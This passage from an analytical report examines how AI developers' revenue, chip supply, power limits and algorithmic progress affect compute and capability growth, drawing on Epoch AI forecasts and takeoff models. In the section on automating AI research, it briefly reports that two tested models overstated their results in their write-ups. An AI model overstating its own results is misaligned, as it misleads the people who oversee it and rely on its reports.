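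Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI's estimate is longer because the delays accumulate. If investors can't judge one step until the previous one is earning money, every later step starts late and takes longer.

Epoch AI has several reservations about this argument. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for a product, and so commit to several steps at once. Developers can sometimes shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. A government determined to win a race could pay for more speed, and robots might eventually build faster. Lead times might also grow by only four months per tenfold step, which would make the delay much shorter. Finally, Epoch AI's forecast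 covers a developer's total compute, and training runs could keep growing faster than that total for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

The slowdown that Epoch AI expected had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and the trend of 2.2-times annual growth would have raised that to about $29 billion a year by mid-2026. The company's president instead said that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Higher chip rents explain part of the difference, but removing a 30% price rise still leaves about $38 billion, well above the trend.

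Growth may still slow in 2027. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year. If that means 12, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with about threefold a year before that.

One explanation for the fast pace is that investors didn't wait for evidence of demand. Anthropic signed contracts running to 2045 before it could know whether customers would need the capacity. Another is that the evidence came quickly, since Anthropic's revenue rose ninefold in ten months. The steady ratio of Anthropic's commitments to its revenue fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, the staged-investment argument would apply much more strongly as soon as revenue growth slowed.

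A developer can also avoid Epoch AI's lead times for building its own capacity by renting what someone else has already built, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus 1. According to Fortune (2026), the owner, Elon Musk, had more compute than xAI's chatbot Grok could fill, while Anthropic had more users than it could serve. Weak demand at one developer thus freed chips for a competitor, which did not have to wait years for a new data centre.

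### Growing by taking a larger share

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because others owned or used most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, generating images and running smaller companies' models.

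In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third every year. Extending the example to the newly added chips shows how quickly they would come to depend on the whole industry:

| Years from the start | Share of all AI compute | Share of the chips added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
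| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year, the two companies could not quadruple their compute even if they bought every new chip in the world. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that limit in the third year. They would also reach it sooner if Google, Meta and xAI tried to grow at the same pace, since the five developers together may already have had nearly half of the world's compute.

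While this headroom lasts, a revenue shortfall at one developer mainly affects who gets the chips. The industry keeps building them for many kinds of customer, including advertising businesses that don't depend on chatbot sales, and a developer with money can outbid the others. Total investment could even slow without affecting the frontier at first. If the world's compute only doubled each year while the two companies still quadrupled theirs, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in two years, and the slowdown wouldn't show in their own compute growth.

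Once the headroom is gone, frontier developers can grow only as fast as the industry builds, and their customers have to pay for most of the building. A fall in their revenue would then reduce the orders that support chip factories and new data centres, and few other buyers could replace those orders. The feedback from revenue to compute would therefore be much stronger around 2030 than it was in 2026.

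Continuing to quadruple compute every year would also become extremely expensive. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of the world's present annual output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop if spending falls short, because the stock of compute would keep growing for years on flat spending and developers can train new models with the compute they have.

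### Power, permits and voters

Some of the delays in building don't depend on money. IDC (2026) argues that competition between frontier companies increasingly depends on land, power, zoning, permits and cooling. Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of capacity. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI. Federal environmental reviews of large projects averaged about four and a half years in the 2010s.

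Local politics is another obstacle, as the votes against data centres in November 2026 showed. A developer can offer a town money, and Anthropic has promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. But a company can't use money to get past a local ban the way it can outbid a rival for chips.

These limits can hide a funding problem. Suppose a developer wants 10 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 but power companies can connect only 6. If sales disappoint and it can afford only 7, it will still build 6, so its spending and models will look the same as they would have with strong sales. The shortfall will become visible only if the developer can no longer afford 6 gigawatts, or if more power becomes available and it doesn't use it.

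Late construction can also help a developer that is short of money. Some of Microsoft's outside suppliers were running late in the autumn of 2026. If that delayed Microsoft's deliveries to Anthropic while Anthropic's sales were weak, Anthropic could cancel the late capacity and reduce its bills. An outsider might then blame the lost capacity entirely on the builders.

Chip rental prices help to distinguish a shortage of power from a shortage of money. Rents rise when power is scarce, because customers compete for the chips already running, as they did for much of 2026, and fall when money is scarce. The unsold Nvidia servers reported in early December could result from either shortage, since a buyer without a powered building can't use more servers. But rental rates fell at the same time, which is harder to explain by a lack of power and looks more like an early sign of weaker demand.

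## How much does capability growth depend on the compute budget?

Even after a budget cut has worked its way past signed contracts and building delays, it slows capability growth only as far as capability depends on compute. Developers also improve their models by finding better methods, and a good method costs almost nothing to reuse. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

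effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which current methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given capability, compared with an earlier set of methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to reach the same capability, so its algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of about 3.3 in a year.

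### If physical compute stopped growing

Suppose a developer's physical compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. Now suppose the developer runs short of money and its physical compute stops growing.

| | Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
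| Normal growth | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 1 year |
| Frozen compute, algorithms unaffected | ×1 | ×3 | ×3 | 2.3 years |
| Frozen compute, algorithmic progress halved | ×1 | ×1.7 | ×1.7 | 4.5 years |

In the last row, efficiency takes two years to triple instead of one, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Halving the pace is a guess, because frontier developers' research compute has grown quickly for as long as anyone has measured their algorithmic progress, so there are no measurements of that progress under slower compute growth.

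Frozen compute is also a harsher condition than a frozen budget, because newer chips do more operations for the same money.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold rate may be too low. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put models that had taken different tests on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If its algorithms kept improving at that rate, a developer whose compute stopped growing would need about 1.8 years to make the progress it used to make in one.

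Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If so, those Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas fourfold annual growth from 2022 to 2026 would have increased training compute about 250-fold.

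The comparison is rough because it involves two companies, and Kaplan says outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude. Other developers may also depend more on the size of their training runs than Anthropic does. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

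A lab can have a large compute budget even if its training runs are small. Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $175 million, less than 3% of the roughly $6.5 billion that Anthropic may have spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the money must have gone to other research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

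### Methods that need scale

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly public recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025 to find out where the efficiency gains came from, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training techniques cut it by 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

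That is far below sixfold, but the experiment covered only published methods and only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in about seven hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times larger.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also think research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Training tends to break down as models and clusters grow, and many of the best-known innovations fixed those failures. A developer whose compute had stopped growing would get little from such fixes.

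Davidson calls methods like these scale-dependent. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token. In Davidson's hypothetical example, this design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore include some gains that appeared only because compute was growing.

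In Davidson's illustration, correcting for this by comparing old and new methods at the same compute lowers the yearly gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. He thinks the real distortion is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in between. This is reassuring for a compute freeze of a few months, but in a freeze of several years the missing compute growth would matter much more, and something like the last row of the table would become plausible.

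Some gains don't depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on a low-effort setting to reach a similar score. Larger models use more compute per token, so using fewer tokens doesn't always mean using less compute. Still, a developer that gets the same work out of fewer tokens can free chips for experiments without buying more.

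### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the most discussed evidence on the pace of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and argues that a model's ability to predict text underlies most of its other abilities.

Raschka (2026) explains how a model's loss is calculated in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the test text is "I really like chocolate", the model is given "I really like", and the loss for the next word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The model's loss on the test is the average of this value over every token. A loss of 0.70 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

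OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

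Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would have suggested a slowdown, because each drop in loss takes more compute than the last.

The curve doesn't show how much of OpenAI's improvement came from a better method and how much came from a larger training run. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates.

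The measurement may also exaggerate the change. The test contains little data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress made before 2026. Training on more code could also lower the loss on the test, which is made of code, without improving the model as much at other tasks.

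### Capability without lower loss

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Capability rose a great deal over the same period, mostly because of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
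|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | – | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly identical for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The GPT-4o figure comes from Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and the others come from Radar Digital. The test setups differed, so small gaps in scores mean little, but a 22-point gap between two models with the same loss is large.

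These gains still required compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains to spending more compute on reinforcement learning. At first, this added little to the total. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. So gains from reinforcement learning depend more on the compute budget as developers keep scaling it up.

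Loss and capability have also diverged in the other direction. Growth in the general capability indices has not sped up anywhere near sevenfold in 2026.

### Delayed research and spare chips

The 2026 acceleration may have been OpenAI catching up. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president described the first of the new models, nicknamed Spud, in much the same way. The company had also bought far more chips in the meantime than its training runs were using, so it could enlarge those runs quickly.

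The dates fit the catch-up account. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also describes very little scaling of pretraining after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired. gw calls the catch-up account the "null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

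The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun 2024) that Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 might simply come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, and Anthropic's own progress doubled in speed in late 2025, so each company had one speed-up. If AI agents were now also speeding up the research itself, OpenAI should have had a second speed-up by late 2025.

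Anthropic's unreleased models are some evidence against explaining rapid improvement by OpenAI's past mistakes, because Anthropic also improved rapidly in the same year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three of these models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a sharply lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on capability. But it is a single model, and Anthropic could have trained it with much more compute than before.

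Money matters more if the catch-up account is right. The 2026 jump would then have come partly from chips that OpenAI had paid for earlier, and a budget cut in 2024 or 2025 would have made the jump smaller. Loss should also fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the old ideas and the spare chips. If loss keeps falling rapidly through 2027 without a matching rise in training compute, automated research will be the better explanation.

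### Can researchers replace chips?

If AI became good enough at improving its own algorithms, progress might race ahead even with a fixed number of chips. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion. In many models of it, the outcome depends on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of the inputs to research

Software progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement helps automated researchers find a larger one. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the researchers' abilities, and the acceleration eventually stops.

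Suppose research inputs have been growing fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, r is about 0.8, and if it grows sixfold, r is about 1.3. (r is the ratio of the logarithms of the two growth factors.) Whether the model predicts an explosion therefore depends on which of these two reasonable estimates of past progress is used. The correction for scale could also matter. The one in Davidson's illustration lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.3 to roughly 1.

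The dispute is partly about how easily research labour, human or automated, can substitute for compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, so extra researchers add nothing without extra chips. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily. Their other estimate, about zero, assumes that only experiments close to the size of a frontier model are useful, so a given stock of chips can run fewer of them as the models grow.

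The two estimates imply different answers to whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some methods work differently at different scales, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough, though improvements in training data seem easier to test on small models. The data cover only four companies, whose staff and compute both grew quickly, so they can't show which estimate is right.

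Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula between these extremes, due to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. The table uses the same weights with each of the three elasticities and gives the pace of progress relative to today's:

| | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.6 |
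|---|---|---|---|
| Half the research compute | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Ten times the labour | 1 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Ten times the labour and half the compute | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

With human researchers only, halving research compute slows progress by a quarter to a half. With ten times the labour, halving compute slows progress by only about a tenth if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.6, but still by half if it is zero.

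### Is the automated labour there yet?

According to Tadepalli, METR's assessment of Anthropic attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's research to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. After counting the added compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. By Greenblatt's formula, the roughly fivefold rise in Anthropic's research compute would alone have doubled the pace of software progress. METR acknowledges that much of its evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

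Direct measures of AI's help with research vary with what they count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is only an input to research, and engineers may be producing more of it just because it takes less effort to write. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast in early 2026, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If all research labour had sped up that much, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would be about 30% faster with no new chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also thought researchers' productivity gains were too small to cause a large acceleration, and suggested that an unusually large, unsustainable rise in training compute might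 explain a recent jump.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method. It gave them a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a method the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

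Compute doesn't seem to have limited those two models. They had money for experiments but didn't find the right idea, so more of the same labour might not have helped much either. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results don't measure the ability to invent one. This is one problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a developer short of money in 2026 could have replaced its experiments with AI researchers.

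Automated researchers also need chips, and they use the same hardware as the experiments they design, whereas a company can pay human researchers from a separate budget. Cheaper models would help a developer get more research out of a smaller budget, but a deep cut in compute would reduce both the number of agents and the number of experiments they could run.

### What a cap on research would do

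In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose slowing AI by having companies move much of their compute away from research that makes models more capable. They estimate that capping such research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which gives a rough idea of how sensitive progress is to research compute.

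The example company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. The cap would cut the capabilities research share by about three-quarters, and the freed chips would mostly go to serving customers and safety research.

The estimate assumes that the cap covers any work that improves capability, including experiments, data preparation, training, and running AI agents for these purposes. The cap works only if companies can't disguise capabilities research as something else, which is why the proposal includes auditors. The estimate also assumes that an intelligence explosion is coming soon enough for a cap in 2027 to delay it. Larsen and Dean published quickly and say they are "not very confident" in any particular detail.

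Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. With the same labour and 23% as much research compute, software progress would run at about half its normal pace, so two years under the cap would delay it by about a year. The formula omits the direct effect of smaller training runs, which would lengthen the delay.

The cap limits a share of compute, so the permitted amount grows with the total. A company that tripled its compute every year would return to its January 2027 level of capabilities research in about sixteen months, though it would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap.

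A revenue shortfall would usually cut research compute much less than the proposed cap would. If a developer had accounts like Anthropic's in early 2026, no savings and no willing investors, a 20% fall in sales might cut its research compute by about 43%. By the same formula, its software progress would slow by about 22%, slightly less than half the cap's effect. Over two years, the developer would lose five or six months of progress. The frontier would lose that much only if every leading developer suffered the same cut, whereas the proposed cap applies to AI companies generally.

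### Which cuts would slow progress most?

Cuts to serving compute would do the least harm to research. Any harm would come later, if the developer had too little capacity to earn money when customers returned.

Shrinking the final training run would probably slow capability growth less than cutting experiments. At Anthropic, a run of 10²⁶ operations is a small part of the research budget, so halving it would save little money and would directly weaken the new model. Cutting experiments would save much more, but it would slow the search for methods that every later model would use. This is less certain for OpenAI, because the catch-up account implies that larger runs contributed a good deal to its progress in 2026.

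How long a compute cut lasts matters more than how deep it is. If a developer's compute quadruples every year and it suddenly loses half, it falls about six months behind its old path, provided growth then resumes at the usual rate. If it instead keeps all its chips but adds none for two years, it falls two years behind, with a sixteenth of the compute it would have had. The sudden loss would probably alarm investors more.

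A long halt in the growth of research compute at all the leading developers would therefore slow progress the most. Algorithms would keep improving for a while, but developers could not use methods that need larger training runs, and reinforcement learning would become too expensive to expand as quickly as before. The halt would do less damage if AI agents became good enough to invent training methods and could learn enough from small experiments. Until then, the developer that gets the most from each experiment can best withstand a long shortage of money, and Anthropic's small training runs suggest that developers differ a good deal in how much they get.

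## What do economic models say about the feedback?

OpenAI's revenue stall is about nine weeks old, which is too recent to show its full effect on capabilities, because money takes years to go from sales to compute to better AI models. An economic model can follow this loop through many rounds. The best-known published ones leave out customer payments, so it helps to start with a small model in which customers pay for everything.

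### A small model of the loop

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer's yearly revenue depends on how good its models are and how far they have spread:

revenue = constant × (effective compute)^α × diffusion

Effective compute is again physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The exponent α (alpha) is the percentage rise in revenue that follows a 1% rise in effective compute. Diffusion is sales growth that comes from more people using what the models can already do. Each year the developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on the next year's compute, and the price of compute stays constant.

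Logarithms make this easier to follow, because growth factors that multiply become rates that add. The log growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so doubling every year is a rate of 0.69 and tripling is 1.10. In these terms:

revenue growth = α × (compute growth + efficiency growth) + diffusion growth

Since a fixed share of revenue buys the compute, the two grow at the same rate once growth is steady. Call that rate g:

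g = α × (g + efficiency growth) + diffusion growth

Subtracting α × g from both sides and dividing by 1 − α gives:

g = (α × efficiency growth + diffusion growth) ÷ (1 − α)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year (a log growth rate of 1.10) and diffusion grows at a log rate of 0.3, which on its own would raise revenue by 35% a year. If α is 0.3, g is (0.33 + 0.3) ÷ 0.7 = 0.90, so compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. If α is 0.5, g is (0.55 + 0.3) ÷ 0.5 = 1.70, so compute grows about 5.5-fold a year.

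| Diffusion growth | Yearly compute growth if α = 0.3 | Yearly compute growth if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.8-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 0 | 1.6-fold | 3.0-fold |

The loop multiplies any slowdown in diffusion by 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is about 1.4 when α is 0.3 and 2 when α is 0.5. If diffusion growth drops from 0.3 to 0.1, revenue growth immediately falls by 0.2. The developer then buys less compute, so its next model earns less, and it buys less again. With α at 0.5, compute growth is 0.2 lower in the first year, 0.3 lower in the second and 0.35 lower in the third, and the reduction eventually settles at 0.4.

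Capability suffers less than compute does, because algorithms keep improving. Adding efficiency growth to g gives the growth of effective compute:

effective compute growth = (efficiency growth + diffusion growth) ÷ (1 − α)

If diffusion stopped, the numerator of this fraction would fall from 1.4 to 1.1, so effective compute would grow about 21% more slowly whatever the value of α. The true effect would probably be larger, because algorithmic progress would slow too.

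OpenAI's growth gives a rough idea of α. Its compute, counted in H100 equivalents, grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while its annualised revenue grew threefold in 2024 and 3.5-fold in 2025. Assuming efficiency tripled each year, α was between 0.3 and 0.4 if diffusion grew at 0.3, or between 0.4 and 0.5 if diffusion contributed nothing. Both assumptions about diffusion fit equally well, so we can't tell from OpenAI's totals how much a slowdown in diffusion would hurt.

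If α is 1 or more, the formula no longer works. Each 1% rise in effective compute brings in at least 1% more revenue, which buys at least 1% more compute, so growth speeds up every year. With α at exactly 1 and the other numbers unchanged, if compute tripled one year, it would grow twelvefold the next. Slower diffusion would delay the explosion in spending but not prevent it. Shortages of chips or power, or the limits of customers' budgets, would soon stop it.

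### Adding outside money

Investment can let a developer's compute grow faster than its revenue, and the same model shows what happens when that investment stops. Suppose α is 0.3 and a developer funded only by its customers has been growing its compute 2.5-fold a year. It spends $10 billion on compute this year, and investors then provide enough money to quadruple that spending every year for three years.

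| $ billion | Compute spending | Paid by customers | Paid by investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Year 2 | 160 | 70 | 90 |
| Year 3 | 640 | 199 | 441 |
| Year 4, without investors | 566 | 566 | 0 |

The extra compute raises revenue growth from 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold a year. But revenue never catches up with spending, and the investors' share rises from 38% to 69%. When investors leave, compute spending falls by 12%, even though revenue nearly tripled in the previous year.

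In year 3 the developer has more than four times the compute it would have had without investors. In year 4 it has about one and a half times as much, and by year 5 the lead is almost gone. In reality it would keep any better methods its researchers had found with the extra chips. OpenAI's position in late 2026 is closest to year 2 of the table, since its customers covered 43% of its costs in the third quarter, although those costs include more than compute.

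### GATE: one planner who can see ahead

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers the world economy. In the model, spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the tasks that people are paid for. This automation raises world output, and part of that output goes back into chips and research. Each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, from a starting level of training compute up to the level needed for full automation.

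In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a single imaginary "social planner" controls all the world's saving and investment, and chooses whatever gives a typical household the most consumption over its lifetime. The model has no AI companies, shareholders or lenders. In the standard version, the planner knows from the start exactly how much compute it takes to automate every task.

The planner can't buy unlimited chips at once because of adjustment costs. A single H100 costs about $30,000, but when the whole world tries to expand its computing quickly, strain on the chip supply chain makes each extra unit cost more. If the total cost rose with the square of the amount bought, for example, doubling one year's purchases would quadruple their cost. The planner therefore has a reason to spread purchases over several years, and a very large budget buys fewer chips per dollar than a small one.

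Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, even with these costs, the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is nearly 17 times David Cahn's $1.5 trillion estimate of actual spending on AI infrastructure in 2026.

The $25 trillion figure reflects how much full automation could be worth. Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI able to do all their work could produce at least that much value annually. Reaching full automation a year earlier would therefore be worth about $50 trillion, so spending $25 trillion would pay off if it brought full automation forward by more than six months. This simplified calculation ignores the cost of running the AI, and the planner also counts benefits that no company could charge for.

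To make the result more realistic, Potlogea and Ho made the planner undervalue research, as companies do when competitors can copy their discoveries. This barely changed first-year investment. They then also gave the planner even odds that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes cut first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending.

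The uncertain planner learns by training a larger model and seeing which tasks it can do. It learns nothing from sales, so a year in which customers ignored a capable new model would not make it more cautious. Real investors often can't tell from a benchmark what a product will earn. Epoch AI has since called the $25 trillion result dubious because investors prefer to scale up in steps.

Slow adoption can't slow capability in GATE through a shortage of AI revenue, because the planner pays for compute out of the whole world's income, to which AI contributes little at first. Epoch AI notes that the investment comes before AI produces much value. Potlogea and Ho accept that critics have a point that GATE leaves out the diffusion of technology. They tested one related friction by assuming that workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks. With that friction and the model's two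 others switched on, world output still grows 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks.

GATE is most useful as an estimate of the level of investment that expectations could justify if someone could collect the benefits, but the model contains no market that would let a developer do so. Potlogea and Ho say they aren't entirely sure why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes, or may have noticed something the model gets wrong.

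### Davidson: investors who wake up

In Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), investors initially underestimate AI and later change their minds. The model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all of them needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. This transition takes 3.6 years in the typical run of the model, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

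Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe much the same loop as the OpenAI finance chief's flywheel, but the full *Takeoff speeds report* doesn't tie investment to AI companies' revenue. The report has two periods, before and after what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments, technology companies and investors realize that AI could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

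Davidson thinks this will happen at the latest when AI is producing that much value, and probably much earlier, because of impressive demonstrations. In the model, it happens when AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, work worth roughly $3 trillion a year. Spending then rises as fast as Davidson thinks the world could manage:

| After "wake up" | Yearly growth | Limit in the model |
|---|---|---|
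| Chips worldwide | 1.2-fold | 10% of world output |
| Chips for the largest training run | 2.6-fold at first, later 1.2-fold | A tenth of the world's computing |
| Research on better chips | 1.2-fold | 3% of world output |
| Research on better algorithms | 1.3-fold | – |

He describes the figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chips, he looked at the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew at log rates of 0.2 to 0.45 a year. He assumes that after "wake up" the constraint shifts from willingness to pay to how fast factories can expand. The largest training run can grow faster than the chip supply for a few years by using a larger share of the chips.

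Slow adoption can matter in this framework only before "wake up". Slow early sales would delay heavy spending by investors if they insisted on seeing revenue, but not if a good demonstration were enough to convince them. After "wake up", hospitals and law firms could ignore AI for years without affecting how many chips factories make.

Davidson's measure of progress also separates capability from adoption. It counts a task once AI can "readily" do it, meaning that the necessary changes to software and working practices would be profitable and would take a firm less than a year if it made them a priority, whether or not it does. He expects capability to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years, and actual use to take around ten, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. But he doesn't expect large delays in adoption in AI research and chip-making, the two industries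 that matter most for further progress.

Davidson also points out that a developer might choose to earn less if it thought its models could speed up its own research. It might use its chips for that and postpone selling to the public. Weak sales would then be poor evidence that its models were weak, and investors would have to accept the lower revenue.

The events of 2026 suggest that investors needed less proof than $3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate in October was about $131 billion, 4% of that sum, yet four American companies had just spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in one quarter. Perhaps existing models could already do 6% of cognitive tasks and firms had not yet put them to use. If not, investors reacted earlier than the model assumes.

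Chip sales have also grown faster than Davidson expected. He put the AI chip market at about $20 billion and cited forecasts that it would grow 15-fold by 2030, to around $300 billion. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's sales alone were running at more than $460 billion a year. Some of that growth comes from higher prices and from factories switching from other kinds of chip, so it doesn't prove that chip production can grow as quickly as spending has.

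### Working backwards from the spending

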